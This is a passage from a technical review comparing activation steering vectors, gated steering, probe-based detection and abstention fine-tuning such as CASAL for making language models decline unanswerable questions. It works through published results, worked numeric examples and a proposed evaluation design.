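A positive $m$ should make the model abstain more, and a negative $m$ less. Subtracting the averages cancels whatever the two sets have in common, but every average difference between them stays in the vector, including differences unrelated to abstention. If the unanswerable prompts were longer than the answerable ones, for example, the vector would partly encode length.

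### Why one vector moves known and unknown questions alike

Suppose a layer's activation had only two numbers. The contrast set has two unknown questions, with activations (5, 3) and (3, 5), and two known ones, with activations (2, −1) and (0, 1). The averages are (4, 4) and (1, 0), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the steering vector (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the model abstains whenever the activation's position along this vector, $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$, is at least 6.

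The table shows four new questions. The fourth column shows the results of adding the vector to every question with a strength of 1, and the last column shows the results of adding it only when a probe fires. The probe uses only the first number and fires when it is above 2.5, a rule that separates the known and unknown questions in the contrast set.

| Question | Activation | Score without steering | Vector added to every question | Vector added when the probe fires |
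|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known A | (0, 1) | 0.8, answers | 1.8, answers | 0.8, answers |
| Known B | (1, 6) | 5.4, answers | 6.4, abstains | 5.4, answers |
| Unknown C | (6, 2) | 5.2, answers | 6.2, abstains | 6.2, abstains |
| Unknown D | (7, 4) | 7.4, abstains | 8.4, abstains | 8.4, abstains |

Adding the vector raises every score by $m$, because $(x + m\hat r)\cdot\hat r = x\cdot\hat r + m$. At $m = 1$, this has the same effect as lowering the model's abstention threshold from 6 to 5. Known question B starts with a higher score than unknown question C, so no strength can make the model decline C and still answer B. At a strength of 5.2 or more, the model would decline all four questions.

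The gated version gets all four questions right, but only because the probe uses information that the vector mixes with something else. Gating on the score along the vector itself would not help, because B scores higher than C there too. The gate also depends on the probe working in the new domain. If known questions in another subject had first numbers above 2.5, the probe would fire on them too, and the gated vector would behave like the ungated one. Kamiński and colleagues' probe failed similarly, firing on nearly all of the maths problems.

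### How much the effect varies between questions

In a real model, however, the layers after the steered one can make the same vector have different effects on different questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure this question by question, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about traits such as sycophancy rather than abstention, and tested them on Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 14B.

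Each question had one option that showed the trait and one that did not. Tan and colleagues measured how much higher the model scored the trait option than the other at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a line to these differences and called its slope the question's steerability. The slope is positive when the vector works as intended and negative when it pushes the model the wrong way.

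Steerability varied widely within every dataset. In several, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions, which a dataset-wide average would hide. Some of the variation came from whether the intended option was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", even though the researchers had balanced these labels when building the vectors.

They then changed the system prompt or added text to the user's message to encourage or discourage the trait. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt usually worked well under the new one. When the datasets were ranked by steerability under each prompt, the rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen1.5, where 1 would mean the same order both times. The order was also fairly similar in the two models (rank correlation 0.77), so steerability depended more on the dataset than on the model.

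These results are encouraging about changes of prompt, but the questions still came from the same datasets. Vectors carried over somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, though this correlation was weak. If the same holds for abstention, a vector would work worst where the model rarely abstains on its own, which is where a developer would most want to use it.

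### Vectors for ambiguous questions and fictional entities

Itai and colleagues built separate vectors for two of the reasons a question can be unanswerable. For ambiguity, they took clear questions and either removed a detail, such as the year in "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?", or substituted a name that several things share. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real entity with a fictional one of the same type. The original and altered questions in each pair therefore share a template and differ as little as possible.

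Kimi K3, a large language model, wrote the pairs and checked them, which left 1,199 pairs for ambiguity and 767 for knowledge. For each kind, the researchers computed a vector from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others. They added each vector to Qwen3-4B at every layer in turn, with strengths from 2 to 32 in both directions, and had another model judge whether each reply was an abstention. They ran every test three times.

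The vectors worked best in the middle layers. At a strength of 16, adding either vector at some of these layers made the model abstain more often on questions that called for it, and subtracting the vector made it abstain less often. Asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, the unsteered model confidently answered 1940. With the ambiguity vector added at layer 19, it noted in its reasoning that there were several pieces of legislation and asked which bill the user meant.

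Abstention also rose on the answerable question in each pair, as the two-dimensional example would predict. The paper plots the two rates for each layer but does not tabulate them, so it is hard to say whether either vector made the model better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The judge checked only for abstention, not whether the remaining answers were correct.

Random vectors of the same length had no clear effect, so the results depend on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the activations, although the researchers ran this control only once. The pattern across layers was nearly the same whether or not the model reasoned at length before answering. The researchers also tested Llama 3.2 3B.

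For comparison, Itai and colleagues also built vectors from unmatched prompts, taking the questions to decline and the questions to answer from separate sources. For missing knowledge, for instance, they contrasted a collection of questions about fictional things with Natural Questions. These vectors had consistently smaller effects than the matched ones. The researchers attribute this to the vectors also capturing other differences between the sources.

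That is plausible, but the comparison favours the matched vectors, because both sets of vectors were tested on new questions from the matched pairs. The weaker effect of the unmatched vectors could be partly a failure to carry over to a different kind of question. The researchers also chose the layer and strength for their main comparisons by the size of the effect, apparently on the same test questions, so the reported effects are probably somewhat larger than a developer would see on fresh ones.

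The ambiguity and knowledge vectors were only slightly similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.163 at the layers where each worked best, but chance would typically give only about 0.02 in a space of 2,560 dimensions. The overlap is enough to matter at high strengths. Adding the ambiguity vector at strength 16 moves the activation about 2.6 units along the knowledge vector (16 × 0.163, ignoring that the two come from neighbouring layers), and the matched vectors already had noticeable effects at small strengths.

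Vectors built from one kind of question also affected the model's answers to other kinds. After the researchers subtracted the ambiguity vector, the model no longer recognised that a country called Pineworth was fictional, and named the fantasy author Stephen R. Donaldson as the writer of its national anthem. The ambiguity vector did not change safety refusals, but a vector built from safety refusals changed abstention on ambiguous questions. Cosine similarity can't explain this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions.

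Itai and colleagues' experiments show that a few dozen matched pairs are enough to change how often a model abstains. They tested no data from outside the matched pairs, so the experiments don't show that the change would carry over to other subjects or kinds of question.

### Directions from passage questions: detection

A direction can also be used as a detector, without changing the model's activations. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for a direction that separates questions a passage can answer from questions it can't. They used two models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and four datasets: SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. RepLiQA's documents were written for the dataset, so a model can't answer from memory.

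For each dataset, Lavi and colleagues computed a candidate direction at every layer and at several token positions from 1,200 training questions. They kept the candidate that, when added to the activations, most increased the probability that the model would begin its reply with "unanswerable". They scored each new question by how far its activation at the same layer and position lay along this direction. They used 800 further questions to set the score threshold for classifying a question as unanswerable.

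On the dataset it came from, a direction did slightly worse than a probe trained by logistic regression, with average F1 scores of 83.7 for Llama and 82.4 for Gemma against the probe's 86.5 and 87.8. On other datasets, the share of unanswerable questions caught fell by an average of 30% for the probe but only 7% for the direction, though the probe still had better F1 scores when MuSiQue was the test set. The direction may do better elsewhere because a trained probe can use any feature that helps on its training set, including ones that are irrelevant to other datasets.

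For each dataset, the table shows the percentages of unanswerable and of answerable questions that the detector marked as unanswerable. The detector used Llama's direction from SQuAD, first with the SQuAD threshold and then with a threshold reset on labelled questions from the new dataset.

| Test set | SQuAD threshold, unanswerable | SQuAD threshold, answerable | Reset threshold, unanswerable | Reset threshold, answerable |
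|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 80.3 | 14.8 | | |
| RepLiQA | 90.5 | 7.1 | 92.0 | 9.1 |
| Natural Questions | 84.7 | 32.9 | 78.7 | 23.9 |
| MuSiQue | 97.9 | 83.6 | 76.7 | 22.8 |

On MuSiQue, the original threshold marked nearly every question as unanswerable, although the direction could separate answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well. When Lavi and colleagues tested Llama's MuSiQue direction and threshold on SQuAD, the detector caught 18.5% of the unanswerable questions, which rose to 78.1% after they reset the threshold. On average, directions with a reset threshold scored 2.6% lower than directions from the test dataset. Resetting the threshold barely helped when Llama's direction from Natural Questions was used on MuSiQue, where the detector still marked 71% of answerable questions as unanswerable.

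Resetting the threshold requires labelled questions from the new dataset, which developers hope to avoid as part of the work. It also makes the comparison with the probe less fair, because the researchers did not reset the probe's threshold. The direction was significantly more accurate than the probe in 21 of 24 transfer tests with a reset threshold, but in only 14 without the reset, by the more favourable of two significance tests.

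Lavi and colleagues then tried the same directions on questions with no passage. On SelfAware, the F1 scores were 46 to 57 with the original thresholds and 71 to 79 after they reset the thresholds. On CREPE, a set of online forum questions, some with false premises, the scores were 36 to 46 before the reset and 59 to 62 after it. If these are averages over the two classes, as in the main experiments, random guessing on a balanced set would score about 50, so the directions detected false premises only weakly.

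The SelfAware result is harder to judge because Kamiński and colleagues found that its two groups of questions differ in style. Those differences couldn't have shaped a direction built from passage questions, but the direction might still respond to them.

Some of the detector's apparent errors come from mislabeled data. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 misclassified questions from SQuAD and Natural Questions and found that 26 had the wrong label.

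### The same directions used for steering

The directions detected unanswerable questions well, but steering with them did not make the models abstain selectively. Lavi and colleagues added each direction to the activations while the models answered questions from the dataset it came from. At the highest strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of the unanswerable questions and 95.2% of the answerable ones, averaged over the datasets. When the directions were subtracted at the same strength, the models abstained on 19.4% of the unanswerable questions and 2.0% of the answerable ones.

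A model that declines 96.8% of one group and 95.2% of the other has a $d'$ of about 0.2, close to no discrimination. The Llama detector in the SQuAD row of the table has a $d'$ of about 1.9. The direction therefore distinguishes fairly well between questions a passage can and cannot answer, but adding it strongly to every question makes the model decline nearly all of them. A moderate strength may give a better balance, but the paper shows results for intermediate strengths only as curves.

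The researchers' selection method may also have favoured a direction that raises abstention whether or not a question is answerable. Their score averages the rise in the probability of "unanswerable" over the validation questions, which seem to include answerable ones, so a direction that makes a model decline everything would score very well. For steering, a developer could instead choose the direction that raises abstention most on unanswerable questions for a given rise on answerable ones.

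### Gated steering in vision-language models

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used both a detector and a steering vector, and tested them mainly on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They built the vector from sparse autoencoder features rather than a difference of averages. They made 20,000 unanswerable questions about images, for example by pairing a question with the wrong image, asking about a missing object, or removing the correct option. They then picked the three features most strongly linked to abstaining and the three most strongly linked to answering.

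The steering vector adds the first three directions and subtracts the other three. A gate, $g$, scales the vector for each question according to $u$, the average activity of the abstention features at the end of the prompt:

$$g = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u - \tau}{T}\right) \qquad \tau = \frac{\bar u_A + \bar u_C}{2} \qquad T = \frac{\bar u_A - \bar u_C}{4}$$

Here $\bar u_A$ and $\bar u_C$ are the averages of $u$ on questions where the model should abstain and where it should answer. With these settings, a typical unanswerable question gets $\sigma(2)$, or 88% of the full steering strength, and a typical answerable one still gets $\sigma(-2)$, or 12%.

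The table gives accuracy without and with steering. A model is correct on an unanswerable question if it abstains. UNK-VQA and the next three tests use questions about images, and the last row averages three sets of maths problems from AbstentionBench.

| Model and test | Correct on answerable | Correct on unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B, UNK-VQA | 37.5% → 31.5% | 33.2% → 50.3% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B, correct option missing | 81.1% → 80.4% | 32.3% → 40.9% |
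| LLaVA 1.6 7B, options don't fit the question | 78.8% → 77.9% | 65.3% → 77.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B, question doesn't fit the image | 76.3% → 75.1% | 78.1% → 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, UNK-VQA | 43.4% → 32.4% | 12.6% → 50.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, correct option missing | 88.3% → 82.3% | 46.9% → 70.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, options don't fit the question | 85.5% → 83.8% | 65.1% → 86.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, question doesn't fit the image | 86.8% → 85.7% | 44.2% → 73.6% |
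| Qwen3.5-2B, three sets of maths problems | 71.3% → 69.2% | 71.0% → 88.2% |

In every test, steering improved abstention but lowered accuracy on answerable questions, by about 1 point in some tests and 11 in the worst. The drop was largest on UNK-VQA, where LLaVA lost about one in six of its correct answers and Qwen one in four.

On UNK-VQA, most of the gated vector's effect looks like a blanket increase in refusals. Hasanov and colleagues also tested adding a constant to the score of the "Unanswerable" option, a method that uses no information about the question. With a constant of 2, LLaVA got 29.4% of the answerable questions and 53.8% of the unanswerable ones right, almost the same as the 29.5% and 54.4% it got with the gated vector at a strength of 7.

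Steering did better when the question didn't fit the image. The researchers count a pair as passed only if the model answers the original question and abstains on its unanswerable version. LLaVA passed 53.4% of the pairs without steering and 57.6% with it, while no constant they tried got above 45.5%. When the correct option was missing, steering raised the pass rate from 24.6% to 30.2%, but rejecting answers with low probability raised it to 41.3%. A prompt encouraging abstention also beat steering in that test and in the one where the options didn't fit the question, although the researchers write that steering was better than the prompt in all three tests.

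The maths result is the paper's best evidence of reach. Hasanov and colleagues chose the features, layer, strength and gate for Qwen3.5-2B on SUM, a set of flawed and intact maths problems, then tested the model on other datasets without further changes. The vector carried over to other maths problems, where steering raised abstention on the unanswerable ones by 17 points with a loss of 2 points on the answerable ones. Rejecting low-probability answers was nearly as good, with 84.9% on the unanswerable problems and 68.9% on the answerable ones. The vector did not carry over to MuSiQue, where a simple baseline did better than steering. The researchers suspect that their features capture flaws visible in the prompt, while a missing fact in MuSiQue becomes apparent only when the model combines several passages.

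### Side effects outside the target

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity, which describe what steering leaves unchanged. General specificity is whether the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity is whether it keeps behaviour closely related to the target. Robust specificity is whether that related behaviour also survives a change in the kind of input. Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, only two had tested control specificity and none had tested robust specificity. In their own experiments on safety refusals, steering that looked safe on ordinary tests did not stay safe when the inputs changed.

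A careful test of an abstention vector would also measure two related behaviours, answering known questions correctly and refusing harmful requests, in the domain the vector came from and in new ones. Itai and colleagues warn that steering meant to reduce excessive abstention could unintentionally weaken safety behaviour. Hasanov and colleagues say that nobody has checked how their method's abstentions are distributed across languages and groups of users.

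Using a separate vector for each reason to refuse may not make steering more selective. Itai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Joad and colleagues of several kinds of refusal, including refusals of underspecified requests. The directions for the different kinds were clearly distinct, but steering along any of them gave much the same trade-off between justified and mistaken refusals.

### Choosing the contrast set, layer, strength and gate

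The contrast set determines which reasons for unanswerability the vector can represent, but including a reason may not be enough. In *Dr. No*, a quarter of the unanswerable questions had the correct option removed, yet steering LLaVA worked least well on such questions. This is likely because the researchers kept only the unanswerable questions on which the unsteered model already chose "Unanswerable". If it seldom did so when the correct option was missing, few such questions would have influenced the choice of features. Filtering this way bases the vector on real abstentions but leaves out the cases where the model most needs help.

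In most of these studies, the best layer was near the middle of the model, at layer 19 or 20 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, 16 of 32 in Llama 3 and 26 or 27 of 48 in Gemma 3. The best layer for detecting unanswerable questions need not be the best for steering. In LLaVA, the strongest abstention feature at layer 24 separated the researchers' own questions with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.872 at layer 16, but they steered at layer 16 for three of the four image tests because it worked better on the validation data. Itai and colleagues found that adding the ambiguity vector in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B changed the model's behaviour, although the activations for ambiguous and clear questions were never well separated there, so a gate based on that vector would probably be unreliable.

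A strength that works in one model can be far too high or too low in another. Before normalisation, the difference between averages was up to about 100 units long in Qwen3-4B but only about 10 in Llama 3.2 3B, so Itai and colleagues tested strengths of 0.25 to 8 in Llama. In Qwen3-4B, a strength of 32 in some settings made more than 10% of replies collapse into repetition or similar failures. The right strength can also vary between tests of the same model, as with LLaVA, which needed 5 on UNK-VQA and 2 on the other image tests. If researchers choose a new strength for every dataset, a good result shows that the direction carries over, but not that a developer could use the vector on a new dataset without labelled questions.

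Gating is the only one of the four choices that can make a single added vector treat known and unknown questions differently by design, but it again requires a threshold that suits the domain. A gate set at Lavi and colleagues' SQuAD threshold would have opened on 84% of MuSiQue's answerable questions. A developer who moves a gated vector to a new domain should expect to reset the gate using at least a small set of labelled questions from that domain. The component tests in *Dr. No* compare the full method with random features and with each half of the vector alone, but not with an ungated version, so they don't show how much of the method's selectivity comes from the gate.

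## Steering against abstention fine-tuning outside the training domain

Gated steering needs a threshold, and a threshold chosen in one domain often fails in another. CASAL, a training method, has no separate gate. Yang and colleagues label questions as known or unknown by counting correct answers out of ten, then train part of one layer to push the activations of the two groups in opposite directions. This builds the steering into the model's weights, so activations don't need to be edited while the model runs. CASAL's test on an unseen dataset is the closest published work comes to comparing steering with fine-tuning outside the training domain.

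### How CASAL builds a steering vector into the weights

Yang and colleagues run Llama 3.1 8B on each labelled question and record its activations at the last token of the question, before and after layer 16 of 32. They then average the activations after the layer over the unknown questions and over the known ones. The difference between the averages, $v = \bar a_u - \bar a_k$, is an ordinary steering vector. Each question gets a target activation:

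$$t_u(x) = a(x) + \alpha v \quad \text{(unknown)} \qquad\qquad t_k(x) = a(x) - \alpha v \quad \text{(known)}$$

The strength $\alpha$ is 4. The researchers then train the layer so that its output, $\hat a(x)$, comes close to these fixed targets:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{unknown}} \lVert t_u(x) - \hat a(x) \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{known}} \lVert t_k(x) - \hat a(x) \rVert^2$$

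Only the layer's feed-forward block changes, and training one of its matrices worked about as well as training the whole block.

In the two-number example from the previous section, the unknown questions averaged (4, 4) and the known ones (1, 0), so $v$ is (3, 4). With a strength of $\alpha = 4$, an unknown question at (5, 3) gets the target (17, 19), and a known one at (2, −1) gets (−10, −17). The averages of the two groups start 5 units apart and their targets are 45 apart, because steering multiplies the distance by $1 + 2\alpha$.

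During training, the label determines which way a question's activation is shifted, but at inference the layer must infer the direction from the activation alone. Suppose that a question with a given activation has probability $p$ of being unknown, with the known and unknown groups weighted equally. If the layer could compute any function of its input, the shift with the lowest loss would be $(2p - 1)\alpha v$. This is $\alpha v$ for a clearly unknown question, $-\alpha v$ for a clearly known one, and zero for one that is equally likely to be either. The layer therefore learns both the vector and a gate that sets the sign and size of the shift. If the cue the gate relies on is missing in a new domain, the shift will be wrong there.

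A blanket increase in refusal also cannot lower this loss, because adding the same shift $s$ to every question changes it from $2\alpha^2\lVert v\rVert^2$ to $2\alpha^2\lVert v\rVert^2 + 2\lVert s\rVert^2$. In ordinary fine-tuning, such an increase can lower the loss.

CASAL does not train the model on abstention text. It relies on the later layers to turn the shifted activation into a response such as "I am unable to verify who Father Jean Bernard is". This probably works because Llama 3.1 8B already declined about half of TriviaQA's unknown questions before training. A base model that doesn't already decline such questions might also need training on abstention text.

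### From TriviaQA to EntityQA

Yang and colleagues trained on TriviaQA and tested on EntityQA, the questions about songs, films, cities and athletes from *Do I Know This Entity?*. Llama 3.1 8B knew 76% of the labelled questions in TriviaQA but only 11% of those in EntityQA. Both sets consist of short factual questions that have answers, so this tests transfer to a new dataset but not to questions that are unanswerable for some other reason.

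The researchers compared CASAL with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The supervised baseline closely resembles R-Tuning with replacement targets, since it uses the same kind of known and unknown labels.

The table gives percentages with the published error ranges. A reply to an unknown question counts as a hallucination unless it contains an abstention phrase. The gap is the abstention rate on unknown questions minus the over-refusal rate, and its error range assumes the two errors are independent.

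| Method | Hallucination rate, EntityQA | Over-refusal, EntityQA | Gap in points, EntityQA | Gap in points, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.1 ± 1.7 | 29.8 ± 1.4 | 47.0 ± 2.2 | 48.2 |
| DPO | 18.3 ± 1.5 | 22.0 ± 1.3 | 59.7 ± 1.9 | 65.5 |
| GRPO | 12.8 ± 4.2 | 17.3 ± 5.6 | 69.9 ± 7.0 | 64.6 |
| CASAL | 11.7 ± 1.7 | 13.8 ± 1.6 | 74.5 ± 2.3 | 72.5 |

CASAL has the best figures, but its lead over reinforcement learning (GRPO) is within the noise, since its ranges for hallucination and over-refusal both lie entirely inside GRPO's. It leads DPO by about 15 points and supervised fine-tuning by about 27, both much larger than the errors.

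Those leads don't show that CASAL carries over better, because most of its advantage on EntityQA was already present in domain. Supervised fine-tuning was 24 points behind CASAL on TriviaQA, and its gap between known and unknown questions shrank by only about 1 point on EntityQA. DPO's gap shrank by about 6 points, while GRPO's and CASAL's grew by 5 and 2. All four methods therefore kept most of their ability to separate known from unknown questions. The supervised baseline may also have been weak. In a separate experiment on TriviaQA's Wikipedia questions, the same method reached a gap of about 61 points on its training source.

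All four methods also hallucinated less on EntityQA than on TriviaQA, the dataset used for training. This is probably because EntityQA's unknown questions often name an obscure person or song, and abstention training seems to work best on unfamiliar names.

Two milder transfer tests in the same paper produced closer results. In one, the models were trained on TriviaQA's Wikipedia questions and tested on its web questions. In the other, they were trained on one group of PopQA questions and tested on another. The table shows the gap on the test questions.

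| Transfer test | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GRPO | CASAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia to web | 49.5 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 55.9 |
| PopQA, group 1 to group 2 | 55.1 | 55.9 | 54.7 | 57.5 |
| TriviaQA to EntityQA | 47.0 | 59.7 | 69.9 | 74.5 |

CASAL's advantage depends heavily on the test. On PopQA, the differences between the methods were smaller than the errors. On the web questions, CASAL led by about 6 points, mostly because it declined fewer known questions. When a vision-language model was asked to name dishes in photographs, CASAL's hallucination rate of 33.3% was close to the 35.1% for supervised fine-tuning.

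### An untrained baseline that appears twice

The EntityQA figures for the untrained model are unreliable. Yang and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 50.74% and an accuracy of 95.82% on known questions, both identical to their figures for the untrained model on TriviaQA's web questions. Elsewhere in the paper, the untrained model's accuracy on EntityQA is 88.59%, and its over-refusal rate is 8.94% instead of 12.89%. Most likely, figures for one dataset ended up in the row for the other.

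The paper reports that CASAL cut hallucination on EntityQA from 50.7% to 11.7%, but the true starting rate could be higher or lower. The comparison among the four trained models is more reliable because it doesn't use that baseline.

The accuracy figures need similar caution. CASAL's accuracy on EntityQA is 95.8% in the transfer test but 89.9% in the paper's main comparison of the methods. The 95.8% accuracy and 13.8% over-refusal also add up to more than 100%, which is possible because Yang and colleagues search each reply separately for the correct answer and for abstention phrases, so a reply can count as both. If the accuracy figure is right, at least two thirds of the replies counted as refusals of known questions also contained the correct answer. The phrase list includes "difficult to" and "do not have", which can occur in ordinary answers.

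The printed list also omits "unable to verify", which recurs in the paper's own sample abstentions, so it is probably incomplete. A judge that read whole replies would give more trustworthy rates on both groups of questions.

### Ordinary steering at run time

Yang and colleagues also compared CASAL with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds the steering vector while the model runs. They don't name the dataset or describe separate training and test domains for this comparison, so it can't count as out-of-domain evidence.

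The two methods reduced hallucination by similar amounts across most layers but differed on known questions, where accuracy with CAA fell from about 90% to about 10% by layer 30. The paper's text says CAA's over-refusal also rose sharply in the later layers, but the figure caption says it stayed at 10% to 15%. If the caption is right, most of the lost accuracy came from wrong or garbled answers rather than abstention.

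A collapse at layer 30 of a 32-layer model is weak evidence of how steering would perform in practice, because steering usually works best near the middle of the model. Yang and colleagues themselves choose CASAL's layer by steering at each candidate layer and keeping the one that lowers hallucination without losing accuracy. A fairer comparison would test CASAL against CAA at CAA's best layer and strength.

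The effect of steering depends heavily on its strength. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) tested the unknown-entity feature in a Gemma model on 400 questions about unknown cities, films, players and songs, changing the feature only at the entity's name. The model abstained on 37.0% of the questions without steering and on 38.5%, or six more questions, when the feature was set near the top of its normal range. Abstention rose to 49.0% when the feature was set to the level reached in the original steering experiments, almost four times the highest value seen without steering. A vector that works only far outside the normal range may damage answers in ways that a count of abstentions would miss. The experiment included no questions about known entities, so it doesn't show how the stronger setting would affect answers to them.

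### Declining a chosen topic

One benchmark compares steering with fine-tuning on material beyond the immediate target, but it tests instructed refusal, not abstention when a model doesn't know the answer. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025) introduced this benchmark, SELECT, in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*. It has 394 harmless concepts arranged in a hierarchy and 156 combinations of them. A model trained or steered to decline every question about rivers, for example, should also decline questions about the Nile, a narrower concept, but still answer questions about oceans or bodies of water in general.

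The study tested prompts, gated steering and fine-tuning. The gate compares a question's activation with a direction for the concept, built from 20 related and 20 unrelated questions. If the similarity is high enough, the system adds a general refusal vector. Supervised fine-tuning used 1,920 training examples per concept. Across all techniques and models, abstention was 19 points lower on narrower concepts than on the target. The table averages the published results for the four open-weight models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, that received every technique. "Neighbouring" concepts are broader concepts and concepts at the same level, which the model should still discuss.

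| Technique | Declined, target concept | Declined, narrower concepts | Declined, neighbouring concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 77.5% | 54.1% | 20.7% |
| Instruction with worked examples | 92.2% | 71.9% | 33.0% |
| Gated steering | 87.2% | 60.7% | 13.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.7% | 79.4% | 30.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 63.1% | 46.1% | 14.9% |

With steering, abstention was 26 points lower on narrower concepts than on the target concept, compared with 7 points lower with supervised fine-tuning. Vasisht and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning offers the best trade-off on single concepts, because it has the smallest gap between the share of narrower questions declined and the share of neighbouring questions answered. But a small gap is not enough to show a good trade-off, since a model that declined half of all questions at random would have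 no gap.

Steering and fine-tuning distinguish narrower concepts from neighbouring ones about equally well. Comparing refusals of the two kinds of concept gives a $d'$ between 1.2 and 1.6 for both methods in all four models, and the methods never differ by more than 0.1 in the same model. Fine-tuning declined more of everything around the target than steering did. It also had the advantage of training data that included 20 questions about narrower concepts.

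The order reversed for combinations of concepts, such as drinking alcohol in parks. Models with supervised fine-tuning answered fewer than half of the neighbouring questions there, and steering had the best balance. For single concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, steering and prompting lost 20% to 60% of their abstention between concepts one step below the target and those five steps below, while the fine-tuned models abstained as often or more often.

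In SELECT, the topic to avoid is the same for every model, and a gate only has to recognise that topic. Recognising a question that a particular model can't answer is a different task, so results on SELECT don't show which method would extend learned abstention further into new domains.

### No direct comparison

No published study appears to compare a plain steering vector with R-Tuning, or a method that followed it, on questions from outside the training domain. Zhang et al., An et al. and Thakur et al. included no steering method in their out-of-domain tests, and CASAL's transfer test includes fine-tuned baselines but no vector added at run time.

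Neither steering nor abstention fine-tuning has reliably outperformed the simplest alternative, a one-line prompt. Such a prompt did better than the probe-based gate that Kamiński and colleagues built, and better than fine-tuning in GRAIT's test on Natural Questions.

### Separating better answers from better abstention

The comparison would need more care than most abstention tests because fine-tuning can also improve the answers themselves. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separate the two effects. They compare methods at the same coverage $c$, the share of questions answered, and measure risk $r$, the share of those answers that are wrong:

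$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of wrong answers that the method corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. One method declines 30 questions, 24 of which the model had answered wrongly, and leaves the other answers unchanged. Its $G_{\text{dis}}$ is 80%, and 16 of its 70 answers are wrong, a risk of 22.9%. A second method declines equally well but also corrects five of the remaining wrong answers, so its risk is 15.7%. Comparing only the risks would make the second method look better at abstaining, although the two abstain equally well.

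Zhang, Wang and colleagues found this pattern in practice. TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method that scores correct answers 1, abstentions 0 and errors −1, had lower risk than a confidence threshold on the untrained model. But the untrained model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined, compared with 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from correcting more answers.

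They then trained models only for accuracy and withheld the least confident answers, using a probe to estimate confidence. At equal coverage, average risk was 8.1 points lower than with R-Tuning and 1.5 points lower than with TruthRL. The study compares fine-tuning with confidence thresholds, not with steering, but the same problem would arise in a comparison with a steering vector. A vector that only makes a model more likely to abstain has $G_{\text{ans}}$ near zero, so fine-tuning could look better at abstaining just because it improves the model's answers.

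### A test that would decide it

A decisive comparison would need the same labelled questions, the same data budget and equal over-refusal in domain for every method.

1. Choose one model and one large pool of factual questions in, say, ten subjects, and label them all by the same rule. Set five subjects aside completely. Collect questions for several grounds of unanswerability, such as false premises, invented entities and missing details, and pair each with an answerable question in matching style. Set these aside too.
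2. Give every method the same training questions. Budgets of 640 and 12,800 would be informative, because Yang and colleagues report that CASAL with 640 examples reduced hallucination at least as much as its fine-tuned rivals did with 12,800.
3. Train R-Tuning with replacement targets, GeoDe and CASAL on those questions. Build a plain steering vector and a gated one from the same questions. Add two methods that leave the weights and activations alone: a one-line instruction to abstain and a confidence threshold.
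4. Measure how many known questions each fine-tuned model declines on in-domain validation questions. Then adjust the vector's strength and the confidence threshold until they decline the same share. If the fine-tuned models differ, use a separate setting for each.
5. Freeze the layer, strength and thresholds, and test every method on the held-out subjects and then on the held-out grounds.
6. Repeat the steering tests with the strength and gate reset on a small labelled sample from the new domain.

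Step 4 adjusts the vector to the fine-tuned model because a vector's strength can take any value, while adjusting the model to the vector is hard. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions it answered barely changed.

The frozen test in step 5 measures the performance a developer would get without new labels. Step 6 shows whether a failure comes from the direction or only from its threshold. The threshold alone was the cause for some of Lavi and colleagues' directions.

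Results could differ between held-out subjects and held-out grounds, because a vector or a layer trained by CASAL may depend on the same signals as Kamiński and colleagues' probes, which carried over reliably only within a ground. Researchers should also decide beforehand how to interpret the results, because there are many layers, strengths and scores to choose from.

The invented results below show why equal over-refusal in the training domain isn't enough by itself. Each pair gives the share of unknown questions declined, then the share of known questions declined.

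| Method | In domain | $d'$ in domain | Held-out subject | $d'$ held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 80% / 15% | 1.88 | 75% / 50% | 0.67 |
| Steering vector | 55% / 15% | 1.16 | 50% / 16% | 0.99 |

On the held-out subject, the fine-tuned model hallucinates on 25% of the unknown questions, compared with 50% for the steered model. But the fine-tuned model loses almost two thirds of its discrimination, while the steered model loses little. The fine-tuned model's abstention therefore carried over less well, though someone who cared only about wrong answers might still prefer that model.

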